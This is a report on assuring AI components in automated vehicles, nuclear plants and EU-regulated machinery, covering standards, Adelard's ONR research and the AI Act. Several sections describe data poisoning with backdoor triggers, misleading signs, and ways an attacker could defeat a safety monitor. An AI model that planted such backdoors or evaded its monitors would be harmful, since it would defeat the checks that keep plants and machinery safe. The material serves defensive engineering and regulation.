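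A worm would therefore be a conventional compromise, whether a person or an AI wrote or steered it. It changes software on a computer, so the usual defences apply, such as dividing the network and checking signatures on updates. AI might change the scale of the attack. Security engineers can sometimes argue that one attack will not work on many vehicles because their software differs, but that argument is weaker if the malware can adapt to each vehicle.

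### Three routes to a wrong perception

A car maker's security argument might rest on the claim that nobody unauthorised can change the vehicle's software, its settings or the messages between its computers. That claim would have been true in the experiments with stickers and printed text. Every program ran as released, and the camera accurately captured what was in front of it. But the safety claim, that the vehicle stops for an obstacle or a stop sign, was false. Burbano and colleagues defined their attacker as someone who could neither touch the vehicle nor break into its computers.

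Attacks through a sensor are older than AI. The thieves who jumped on the roof of a car to unlock it gave its rollover sensor a false input. An engineer could work out from the car's design that weight on the roof would open the doors, and then change that rule, but a trained model contains no such rule. The safety case must therefore claim instead that something else keeps the vehicle safe even if a misleading picture exists. A monitor may support that claim, and Britain's nuclear regulator has commissioned research on when it can.

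A second kind of sensor can also help. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In its simplified example, a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, one misses once and one misses twice. Allowing for the limited data, the estimated failure rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about one in 91,000.

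Suppose the best of the three sensors is the camera, and an attacker has found a pattern that always stops it from detecting a pedestrian. The car then brakes only if both of the other sensors work. The chance that at least one of them fails is about one in 200, which is about 450 times the earlier chance of failure, but the car still brakes 99.5 per cent of the time. Using different kinds of sensor is a strong defence against an attack on one of them, provided that the attacker's pattern affects only the camera.

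Checking the camera against other sensors does not work for every task. A lidar can confirm that something solid is in the road, but neither it nor a radar can normally read a speed limit. If a decision depends on the meaning of a sign, the vehicle has nothing to check the camera against, except perhaps a stored map. Extra sensors also do not help if one model combines all their data and still follows a written instruction.

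Attackers can also tamper with a model before it is installed in the vehicle. They might poison the training data, for example by adding pictures in which a small mark appears next to a pedestrian and the label is "clear road". The model may behave normally until that mark appears. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. If the model is wrong in 1 per cent of ordinary pictures and in every picture with the mark, a test on 10,000 ordinary pictures will give an error rate of about 1 per cent. A digital signature does not help either, because the manufacturer trains the model on the poisoned pictures and then signs it in good faith.

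An attacker's remaining route is to alter the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. This could happen in the manufacturer's storage, during an update or in the vehicle. It resembles ordinary software tampering, and a signature detects any change made after signing. Engineers cannot tell from the altered weights how the model will now behave, so the practical response is to reject the file and restore the approved one.

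Bloomfield and colleagues listed training data, openly available machine-learning software and complex chains of tools among the unsolved supply-chain problems in assurance. For example, the object detector in their own cart was a version of a publicly downloadable model, and anyone who builds on such a model relies on security claims about people they don't know.

### How the car standards divide the work

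Four standards deal with different reasons an automated vehicle might do something dangerous. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (Czekster, 2025) treats the first three in the table below as central references for the industry. The examples use the golf cart, although the project did not apply all these standards to it.

| Standard | Subject | Example |
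|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011, revised 2018) | Faults in hardware and software | The camera feed goes dead |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Limits of performance when nothing is broken, and foreseeable misuse | The detector labels a car "bed" |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity | Someone sends false data to the planner |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, including their data and tools | The training pictures include too few cars seen from behind |

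The boundaries between these standards cause trouble even without attackers. Under ISO 26262, engineers start from a specification of what the vehicle should do and look for departures from it. According to Werling and colleagues, this assumes that the specification itself is safe. If it doesn't say that the car must slow down for potholes, an analysis of faults won't reveal the omission. The standard also calls for engineers to correct every error they find, which is impossible for a detector that will always miss a few pedestrians. ISO 21448 covers such limits but uses a separate vocabulary and process. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning, but assumes that somebody has already worked out how well the AI component must perform. Werling and colleagues found that the standards overlap in places and may leave "responsibility gaps" in others.

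*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how analysis under ISO 26262 can underrate the risk from a component. The standard grades hazards from A to D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. Hazards below grade A need only ordinary quality management. The four engineers, from the chip maker Qualcomm, analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A trained model helps to decide which roads are suitable. The fault analysis put unintended activation of the feature below grade A because the driver remains responsible. But if the model wrongly accepts a road, drivers may let go of the wheel where they need to steer. An analysis under ISO 21448 found that this could cause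 severe injuries.

The low grade could also mislead a security team. If the team takes its list of safety-critical components from the fault analysis, it will spend little effort protecting this model or its training images, and nobody will ask whether an outsider could make an unsuitable road look suitable.

The standards cover some of the three routes into a trained model better than others. Altered weights are the easiest to place, because an attacker has changed a file and ISO/SAE 21434 covers that. Poisoned data concern two standards, since one team manages the data for ISO/PAS 8800 and another considers attackers, but the teams can deal with the problem if they talk to each other. A misleading sign is the hardest case. The people looking for faults will find nothing broken. The people studying performance limits may have tested thousands of ordinary signs, including damaged and dirty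 ones, but, as with the glare that fools the press camera, the error rate they measured does not apply to an attack. The AI team can show that the model meets its required error rate, and the security team can show that nobody has broken into anything, so both can do their jobs properly without either dealing with the misleading sign.

A security team can address this problem under ISO/SAE 21434. In the presentation *PAS 11281*, Stroud (2026) says that the standard covers safety threats as well as financial, operational and privacy threats, but that it offers a general framework for managing risk and no guidance on specific controls. He thinks PAS 11281 fills that gap, though he helped to write it. UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks. The regulators' proposed interpretation of it gives his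 view some support, because it suggests using PAS 11281 to consider safety and security together. European law also imposes separate duties on the cybersecurity of AI.

The 2018 edition of the code does not fully address attacks on perception either. BSI asks for a risk assessment that covers at least four classes of attack: technical (such as hacking), sociotechnical (such as deceiving staff), supply chain (such as swapping components) and physical (such as destroying equipment). An attack that uses a printed sign, without damaging anything or accessing a computer, matches none of these examples, although a careful team could still include it. Adelard is now revising the code. In June 2026 Stroud invited suggestions and announced a public review for October, so there was an opportunity to add attacks on perception.

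A team can add an entry to the HAZOP for the connection between the camera and the detector without waiting for a new edition. The deviation is that the picture is genuine but the model's output is wrong. The causes include glare, an unusual vehicle and a sign that somebody designed to produce the error, and the hazards are a collision and a stop in a dangerous place. One recommended check might be a rule that no text in the scene can cancel braking for an obstacle that the lidar has detected. The AI specialists would have to supply evidence of how often the model errs, the security specialists would have to state what they assume about the person who makes such a sign, and the safety engineers would have to show that the vehicle still stops in time.

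## The UK nuclear regulator's research on AI in plants

British nuclear plants already find it hard to approve a smart sensor whose software changes only when somebody patches it, and a trained model is harder still to approve. In 2020 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) first commissioned Adelard, a consultancy, to study the problem, and Adelard completed two more reports in March 2026. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) examines why AI is difficult to assure and what a plant can build around it. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) grades the risks of different uses and proposes an order in which to tackle them.

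Both reports start from the judgement that nobody can currently show an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software. ONR's two usual arguments for a device, that it was developed well and that it was independently examined, are hard to make for AI. Good practice for developing models is still unsettled, and with most models an independent examiner can do little except feed in examples and look at the outputs. Adelard therefore expects a plant's operator to justify the whole system around the AI.

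### The AI-modulated system

Adelard calls this whole an "AI-modulated system", meaning a system of people and technology in which AI influences what happens. It avoided the more common term "AI-enabled" because that implies that AI is beneficial.

In an invented example, a plant uses a trained model to adjust a cooling-water valve and save pumping energy. The AI component is the model, which takes temperature readings as input and sets the valve position. The AI-modulated system also includes the sensors, the valve, the operators and their procedures, and the work done before installation, such as collecting training data. If the model runs on another company's computers, the system includes those too. Engineers need this wide boundary because a mistake in any of these parts, or an attack that starts there, could put the valve in a dangerous position.

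A plant can justify the AI by showing that the AI's failures do no harm, that something else prevents them from doing harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. A mechanical stop that keeps the valve from closing too far might be enough to show that failures do no harm. But as Adelard points out, a random number generator would be equally safe behind such limits, so the plant must also show that the AI is worth having. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC), gives an example of AI that could remove more risk than it adds. When AI is used for work in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling hazardous material, the risk that it damages the box may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid.

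### Autonomy, consequences and detection

The first of Adelard's two risk tables covers how much the AI may do without a person. The valve examples are this report's additions.

| Level of autonomy | What the AI does | Example | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Gives operators information | Forecasts the water temperature | Low |
| Advice | Suggests actions that an operator must accept | Suggests closing the valve slightly | Low |
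| Limited control | Takes simple actions within set limits, while an operator can intervene | Moves the valve | Medium |
| Full autonomy | Plans sequences of actions across several systems | Runs the valve, pumps and heat source together | High |

These grades are relative, and Adelard warns that even an AI that only gives advice could pose a high risk if it misled operators about a critical decision. It recommends trying methods on the first three levels before attempting full autonomy. For now, it expects full autonomy to make sense only where everything the AI could do is safe, as with a robot in an enclosed space.

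The second table combines the effect of a failure on the plant's safety functions with the chance of noticing it.

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

A failure is detectable if an ordinary monitor or a person would probably notice it when it happens or soon afterwards. An undetectable failure may go unnoticed until it starts to harm other parts of the plant. In 2024, the three regulators had used a simpler scheme that plotted autonomy against the significance of failure. In that scheme, high autonomy means people may not have time to check an answer before the plant acts on it. Engineers may have weeks to check an AI's proposed design for a safety system, but only seconds to check its command to a valve.

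Neither table includes how often the AI fails, although risk normally combines severity with probability. Adelard left frequency out because a model's failure rate on inputs unlike its training data is very difficult to estimate and may change whenever the developers retrain it. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC said that no method existed for quantifying an AI component's probability of failure. A plant therefore cannot use either table to show that it meets a numerical safety target, since one model might fail once a day and another in the same cell once a decade.

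The omission does make the table easier to apply to attacks, whose frequency is also disputed. An analyst can ask what a malicious valve command would do and whether anyone would notice it, without first deciding how many attackers to expect.

### Four classes of deployment

Adelard sorts possible uses into four classes, roughly in order of difficulty. The first covers uses with minimal safety risk, such as predicting when a part needs maintenance. The safety case for these depends on non-interference, the claim that the AI's failures cannot disturb the safety functions. This can be harder to show than it looks. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe an AI that recommends less maintenance on a turbine, which then trips more often. Because each trip can shut down the reactor, the reactor's protection system has to act more often than its designers intended.

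In the second class, the AI has a safety-related job, but ordinary equipment can contain its mistakes. Examples are the cooling valve and an AI that can shut down a process early, with a conventional shutdown system as backup.

The third class covers safety-related jobs that ordinary equipment cannot fully check. Adelard considers these tolerable only if the consequences of failure are low enough, for example because the system has a safe state. One possible design pairs a large neural network with a simpler model, such as a decision tree whose rules people can read, and gives the simpler model a veto.

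The fourth class is for safety-critical jobs. The plant would have to restrict the AI severely, perhaps by requiring effective human supervision, and show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Adelard acknowledges that restrictions strict enough to make such a system safe may remove the reason for using AI.

Plants would start with the simpler and less critical uses, while research proceeded on all four classes at once. Adelard divides the work into three overlapping phases and thinks the nuclear industry is still early in the first, which should take one to two years. Critical uses, such as AI in control rooms, belong to the third phase, which has a horizon of three to ten years.

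The route map lists security-informed safety as a stream of research, alongside data, human factors and hazard analysis. It is not yet a method a plant could follow. None of the route map's eleven priorities for future research specifically concerns attackers.

### How a monitor contains the AI

For the second class in particular, the safety case depends on monitors. To design a monitor, engineers start with three sets of conditions. The safe region is the set in which the plant stays safe, which engineers derive from the hazard analysis. The effective region is the set in which the supplier has shown that the AI works. The operational envelope, the range expected in normal use, should lie inside both. In the cooling example, the equipment is safe while the water stays below 80 °C, the supplier tested the model between 20 and 65 °C, and the water is normally between 30 and 60 °C.

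The designers then decide what the AI may do. Here it may set the valve anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent open. Adelard distinguishes three kinds of monitor that could watch over it:

- An environment monitor checks that the inputs are of a kind the AI can handle, so it raises an alarm if the water is hotter than 65 °C.
- A health monitor looks inside the AI for signs of uncertainty.
- A behaviour monitor checks the outputs and their effects. It blocks any command to close the valve below 40 per cent and disconnects the AI if the water reaches 70 °C.

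The monitors are not equally dependable. Checking a temperature against a range is easy, but checking whether a camera image resembles the training images may take another trained model with the same weaknesses. A health monitor is usually part of the AI or depends on its outputs, so it may be wrong when the AI is. Adelard advises against treating a model's confidence score as a probability. A behaviour monitor works best when the output is simple, such as a valve position.

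When a monitor finds a problem, the system may recover without help if the plant is still in both the safe and the effective regions. Otherwise the monitor moves the plant to a safe state, hands control to someone else, or does both. The cooling monitor disconnects the AI, opens the valve fully and alerts an operator, which wastes energy but keeps the equipment cool.

The monitor must also act early enough. Suppose the water warms by 2 °C a minute when cooling is inadequate, and opening the valve takes three minutes to have any effect. If the monitor acts at 70 °C, the temperature peaks at 76 °C, which is 4 °C below the limit. If it acts at 78 °C, the temperature peaks at 84 °C, which puts the equipment in danger.

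An operator may need longer than three minutes to take over. Adelard expects most handovers to go to a person, because no conventional program can do the AI's job. But a person who has watched a reliable system for months may not be ready to step in. Adelard also warns that organisations often include a human as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for AI mistakes that were hard to spot. Tighter limits on the AI reduce the need for handovers, but also its benefits. For example, if the designers allowed the valve to move only between 85 and 90 per cent, the AI would be very safe but would save almost nothing.

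### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want this kind of design to become the general rule. Their contrast between "safe AI" and the "safe use of AI" restates their earlier one between assuring the model and trusting it as little as possible. People tend to rely more on making the model safe as AI makes up more of a system, which Bloomfield and Rushby think is the opposite of what is needed. Large language models have huge numbers of rare defects, so further training will always leave some.

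They also argue that a system with a specific purpose is easier to analyse than a general-purpose model. Engineers can list what might go wrong with a cooling valve, estimate the damage and work out how dependable the system must be. Nobody can do this for a language model without knowing where it will be used. In an earlier paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) criticised AI companies for dealing with a model's faults by adjusting the model itself, which they said "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse".

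A monitor enforces only the limits that engineers thought to give it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements, and the failures came from the requirements themselves. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS, whose developers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. Similarly, a well-built monitor on the cooling valve would not protect against a hazard that nobody had identified, such as damage from moving the valve too often.

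Plausible mistakes are a bigger difficulty for the argument. Suppose an AI examines an X-ray of a defective weld and reports no defect. This is the usual answer, so no limit on the AI's outputs will catch the mistake. A person or another system has to examine the X-ray again. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking such work will probably involve more AI, and they want the checkers to be different from the systems being monitored and demonstrably more reliable. That condition is demanding, and if a second model did read X-rays more reliably than the first, the plant could use the second one instead.

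Their condition is more realistic where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, an AI might propose a sequence of valve movements, and a conventional simulation could test it before the plant carries it out. Adelard notes that such an AI could even fail most of the time, provided the check reliably picks out a good proposal. The weld example has no such easy check. Two models trained on different pictures may make different mistakes, but if the same expert mislabelled a type of crack in both sets, both models will probably miss it.

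### When an attacker reaches the monitor

Adelard's grading depends on whether a monitor can detect the AI's failures. The claims below about attacks on the monitor are this report's inferences from that grading, not Adelard's findings.

A monitor detects failures only while it works as designed. An attacker could disable the cooling monitor or, less conspicuously, raise the temperature at which it acts from 70 to 78 °C. The altered monitor would pass any test that checked only whether it disconnects the AI, but in an emergency the water would reach 84 °C.

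The attacker might not need to tamper with the monitor. Suppose the AI and the monitor read the same temperature sensor, and the attacker makes it read 15 °C too low. When the water is at 80 °C, both receive a reading of 65 °C, which is within the range the supplier tested. That reading would not trigger the AI to open the valve further or the monitor to intervene.

In all three cases the plant's documents still describe the AI's failures as detectable, although they no longer are. The risk moves from low to medium if the AI has a minor impact on safety functions, and from medium to high if the impact is significant. The system may also no longer belong in the second class of deployment, because ordinary equipment no longer keeps the AI's mistakes contained.

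The change in risk can be much larger than one step in the table. Once an attacker has disabled the monitor, multiplying the AI's failure rate by the monitor's is no longer valid, as with the alarm and shutdown system on the pressure vessel.

The risk is low in both rows of the "no impact" column, but a system belongs there only if the claim of non-interference holds, and an attacker may be able to make that claim false too. A maintenance tool that shares a network with a safety controller could give an intruder a way to reach the controller. Adelard notes that models needing a lot of computing power may run on remote cloud computers, which would add the kind of outside connection that ONR already advises plants to avoid for safety systems.

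An attacker who controls the AI could also defeat the monitor without tampering with it. Engineers judge whether failures are detectable by considering accidental ones, many of which are obvious, but an attacker can choose wrong answers that look right. Adelard warns that models trained by other companies may contain backdoors, which make them misbehave only in particular circumstances. The attacker could also make the AI hold the valve at 40 per cent when the water is warm, so that the temperature keeps reaching 70 °C and the monitor keeps disconnecting the AI. Operators might then switch the monitor off, as a railway might switch off its radio-stop receivers after too many false alarms.

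Hard limits protect against an attacker better than checks that look for signs of error. As long as the monitor is intact, the valve stays at least 40 per cent open whatever the attacker makes the AI request. A mechanical stop on the valve would give the same protection even if the attacker controlled both the AI and the monitor. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also favour limits controlled by conventional systems, together with isolation and, possibly, monitoring for attempts to manipulate the AI. They say there are probably new ways to alter an AI's behaviour maliciously, for example through its training data, but their paper does not cover the risk that AI-related intrusion techniques pose to nuclear facilities.

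For the cooling valve, the monitor should have its own temperature sensor, preferably of a different type, and no network connection that lets anyone change its settings. Changing the trip temperature could require a physical key. The regular test should measure the temperature at which the monitor acts, not just whether it acts. Each precaution adds a checkable security claim to the safety case, such as "nobody can change the trip temperature without the key".

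### Trying it out in a sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets companies and regulators work through a realistic proposal before anyone asks for approval. ONR and the Environment Agency ran their first one for AI in 2023, with two proposed uses. Adelard wrote example safety, security and environment cases for them and identified the parts that were hard to assure. One lesson from the pilot was that plant operators need to watch for changes in an AI's behaviour as equipment such as motors ages.

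ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), published in April, describes a second, seven-month project. Four nuclear companies brought proposals for inspecting welds and handling radioactive waste. All the proposals used computer vision models that do one narrow task and stop learning after training.

In the weld proposal, one model detects defects in X-ray images and another classifies them by whether they need action. A qualified radiographer reviews every image the AI flags for action, but only a sample of those it clears. The target is to detect 90 per cent of the defects that need action, with 95 per cent confidence, which is the current industry standard. The smallest test that could support this claim would contain 29 such defects, and the AI would have to find them all. A system that detected only 90 per cent would pass with probability 0.9^29, or about 4.7 per cent. Examples are scarce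 even for training, because nuclear manufacturers produce few bad welds.

Under this target, much depends on the other protections. If there are 1,000 defects that need action and the AI misses 100, a radiographer who rechecks 5 per cent (an invented figure) of the cleared images will find about five of them, and the other 95 will get past the inspection. ONR stresses the balance between false alarms, which cause extra work, and missed defects, which create a safety risk. If a software setting controls this balance, an attacker could change it so that the AI clears more bad welds, so the setting needs as much protection as the monitor's trip temperature.

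The waste proposals covered two tasks. In one, an AI uses video of drops of radioactive sludge to estimate how runny the sludge is, then advises an operator how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target is to judge at least two of every three drops correctly. If each judgement were right 90 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, at least two of the three would be right 97 per cent of the time. Using three drops would not give this benefit if the same badly adjusted camera filmed them all, because the same error could affect each one.

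The other task is to separate intermediate-level waste from low-level waste. The AI picks out items by sight, and a conventional detector then checks their gamma radiation. The AI currently detects about 80 per cent of the items, while the existing manual process, which also uses gamma checks, has sent no waste to the wrong place. The companies want to work faster while keeping that record. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority has estimated that automated sorting could save more than £400 million. The gamma detector is a good example of a simple check on an AI, but relying on it makes its alarm level an obvious target for an attacker to change.

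The participants wrote mock assurance cases in the claims, arguments, evidence format. The three main claims were that the requirements are good enough, that the system meets them initially, and that it will meet them in the future. The last two closely resemble "OK initially" and "OK in future" from the 2013 device case. ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with British nuclear regulation, though it cautions that this is not a formal regulatory position. It also sees signs that a suitable architecture may make it possible to show that some uses of AI are adequately safe.

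The security findings are short and concern the supply chain. ONR calls AI systems "uniquely susceptible to adversarial attacks" and wants companies to keep rigorous records of where outside data, models and software came from, investigate their suppliers carefully, and treat security as a continuous obligation rather than a single check. These measures would help against poisoned training data and backdoors, but less against someone who alters a gamma detector or a software setting after installation.

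Security guidance covers more of the period after installation. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which is about the computers that control physical equipment. It advises operators of all kinds of critical infrastructure to understand AI, consider whether it suits the particular industrial use, set up governance and testing, build in oversight and fail-safe measures, and include AI in their incident response plans. A nuclear plant could combine this with Adelard's approach. The incident plan would specify who disconnects the AI when somebody suspects that its monitor has been altered, and the hazard analysis would determine what position to leave the valve in.

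## European law: three sets of duties on one machine

Suppose the maker of the metal press replaces the light beam with the camera and its trained model. Before selling the new press in the European Union, the maker must put the CE mark on it, which declares that the product meets the EU laws that apply to it. Three of those laws affect the camera. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers injuries from machines. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers the security of hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks.

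Many of the products in the earlier cases fall under other rules. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover infusion pumps or cars, which are covered by separate laws with their own security requirements. The Machinery Regulation excludes cars, trains and some nuclear equipment. The three sets of duties overlap most clearly on a factory machine.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

Only a small part of these duties applies so far.

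| Date | What starts to apply to the press |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006 |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | AI requirements for machinery |

The last date comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The press would originally have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly, and these do not include the articles on risk management and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation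 through delegated acts, detailed rules that the EU's legislators have empowered it to adopt.

The AI duties will therefore reach the press maker through machinery law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational-risk organisation, cautions that the practical effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. Until those acts apply, neither law sets a quality standard for the training pictures of a camera that protects people's hands.

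The AI Act still determines which AI systems are "high-risk". For machinery, these are mainly safety components in products that require outside assessment. Under the Omnibus, an AI that only adjusts the press's speed to save energy is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. The maker of such an AI has to show that the AI does not interfere with safety, much as a nuclear plant has to for a maintenance tool.

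### Corruption and malicious attempts

The Machinery Regulation has a section on "protection against corruption", meaning unwanted changes to software or data, whether accidental or deliberate. Connecting another device to the machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data on which safety depends and protect them adequately. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running and must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.

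These requirements cover the intruder's use of the maintenance port to lengthen the press's stopping delay. A factory password would probably not count as adequate protection for the port. If someone got in anyway, the machine would record the change, but a person would still have to look at the record.

Another section requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". This duty applies even if an attacker corrupts nothing. Blinding the camera with a lamp, for example, leaves the software untouched but is still a malicious attempt that leads to a hazard. The Machinery Regulation appears to cover such attacks, which have no obvious place in the car standards.

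It does not define a "reasonably foreseeable" attack. An attack that researchers have demonstrated on similar cameras presumably qualifies. One that needs rare skills is harder to classify, and the answer may change as AI makes those skills more widely available. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, limit the maker's duty to attacks that affect safety, so the duty does not cover the theft of production data.

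Further rules apply to machines that learn. A machine must not change its own settings or rules during learning if the change could be hazardous, and it must stay within its defined task and movement space. It must keep data on safety-related decisions for a year and a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. The Machinery Regulation requires these records "exclusively" so that the maker can demonstrate conformity to an authority. This restriction is odd because the records would also help someone investigate an attack.

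An independent assessor authorised by a member state, called a notified body, must assess any safety function with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The recitals cite the opacity of such systems and their dependence on data as reasons, but exempt software that cannot learn or evolve. It is unclear whether the press camera is exempt, because it learned from pictures but stopped learning before it left the factory. This may make little difference for now. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and their makers can avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, but no such standard exists yet for AI.

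### The requirements from the AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system that runs throughout the life of a high-risk AI system. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must evaluate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and update the evaluation with what it learns after the product is on sale. It must then take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable, and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. For the camera, a threshold might be that it misses at most one hand in 10,000 under each kind of lighting expected at the press.

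Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy is how well the camera detects hands, and the maker has to state the figures in the instructions. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, such as a dirty lens, and the maker might achieve it by keeping the old light beam as a backup. Cybersecurity means resisting people who try to change what the system does. The article names poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes, so it covers both the training pictures and the lamp.

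The delegated acts must reflect these articles, along with those on data quality, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They could omit part of Article 9, because the sentence in the Omnibus that lets the Commission add "health and safety requirements" does not mention fundamental rights. If the camera detected dark skin less reliably than light skin, a health and safety requirement would still cover the defect, because it could injure someone. But such a requirement might not cover the loss of privacy if the camera also recorded how fast each worker moved.

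### Vulnerabilities, updates and a 24-hour deadline

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, much of the manufacturer's work comes after the sale. The manufacturer must keep a list of the software components in the press, test the product's security regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay. It must also provide security updates for a stated support period, normally at least five years. The law firm Linklaters reports that the Commission's draft guidance did not treat five years as right for every product, and a press may well stay in use for longer.

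Where technically feasible, manufacturers must issue security updates separately from new features, so that customers can stay protected without accepting new features. This is difficult with a trained model, because nobody can separate the security changes made by retraining from the other changes.

The recitals exempt industrial products from automatic updates that could interfere with operations, so the factory can install an update when it will disrupt production least. The manufacturer must still tell its customers about the vulnerability and make the update available promptly. A separate EU directive can also make the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a missing security update.

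The reporting duties already apply. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that manufacturers must report within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, or that a severe security incident has occurred. This first report is a brief warning to a national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, followed by a final report. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

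The same attack can also trigger other reports. Under the Machinery Regulation, a maker must immediately inform the national authorities if it has reason to believe that a machine it sold does not conform and endangers people. The AI Act generally allows up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and the delegated acts will have to reflect that duty. If an intruder exploits a flaw to lengthen the stopping delay, the security report is due even if nobody is hurt, but the machinery report depends on somebody realising that the delay protects hands. A security team that treats the event as a computer problem may meet its own deadline and never alert the people responsible for machine safety.

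### Three definitions of risk

All three laws define risk as a combination of likelihood and severity, but they do not measure the same things.

| Law | Likelihood of | Severity of |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | An injury or damage to health | That injury or damage |
| AI Act | Harm, including to fundamental rights | That harm |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A security incident | The loss or disruption it causes |

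Suppose, with invented figures, that an intruder changes the stopping delay on a given press once in 100 years, and that one such intrusion in 50 crushes a hand before anyone notices. The likelihood for the security file is 0.01 a year. For the machinery file it is

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 a year,

or one injury in 5,000 years. An engineer who copied the first figure into the machinery file would overstate the chance of injury fifty times.

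Some events matter under only one definition. Ransomware that stops every press in a factory for a week is a serious risk under the Cyber Resilience Act, but it matters under the Machinery Regulation only if the stop, or the restart, could hurt someone. Low winter sun that blinds the camera is a risk of injury but not a security incident. The same risk may therefore be correctly graded "high" in one file and "low" in another, and a reviewer who compares only the grades cannot tell a real contradiction from a difference in definitions.

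### Evidence that serves two laws

The same test is often relevant to several duties. A test showing that the press rejects any model without a valid digital signature is evidence that the maker protects safety software from corruption, distributes updates securely and prevents an attacker from substituting another model. Under these laws, meeting one duty automatically counts towards meeting another only in certain cases.

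The Machinery Regulation accepts a certificate from an official EU cybersecurity scheme as evidence for its requirements on corruption and control systems, to the extent that the certificate covers them. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act carries less weight. According to that Act's recitals, compliance could make the machinery requirements easier to meet, but the manufacturer has to demonstrate the connection. For example, the signature test would help to meet the corruption requirement, but it provides no evidence about the lamp.

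Under a stronger rule, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers that part. The system still needs separate evidence of accuracy and robustness. The Omnibus repeated this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible, but it also stopped Article 15 from applying directly to machinery. The press maker may therefore be unable to rely on the rule unless the delegated acts contain a similar one.

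The maker signs a single declaration of conformity for all the laws that require one. The recitals allow this to be a dossier of individual declarations, so it can combine declarations whose supporting arguments nobody has compared.

### When a security update requires a new assessment

Patching a certified device can invalidate the evidence for it, as the nuclear sensors showed. Whether the law then requires a new conformity assessment depends on whether the change is a "substantial modification", a term the laws define differently.

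Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a change is a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. The recitals exclude a security update that lowers the cybersecurity risk and does not change the intended purpose, even if it changes how the product performs. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, however, under the Commission's guidance of July 2026 an update may qualify as a substantial modification despite its security objective. Jones Day notes that the guidance is not binding, but authorities are expected to follow it.

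The Machinery Regulation sets three conditions. The change must be one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. It must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require new protection, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

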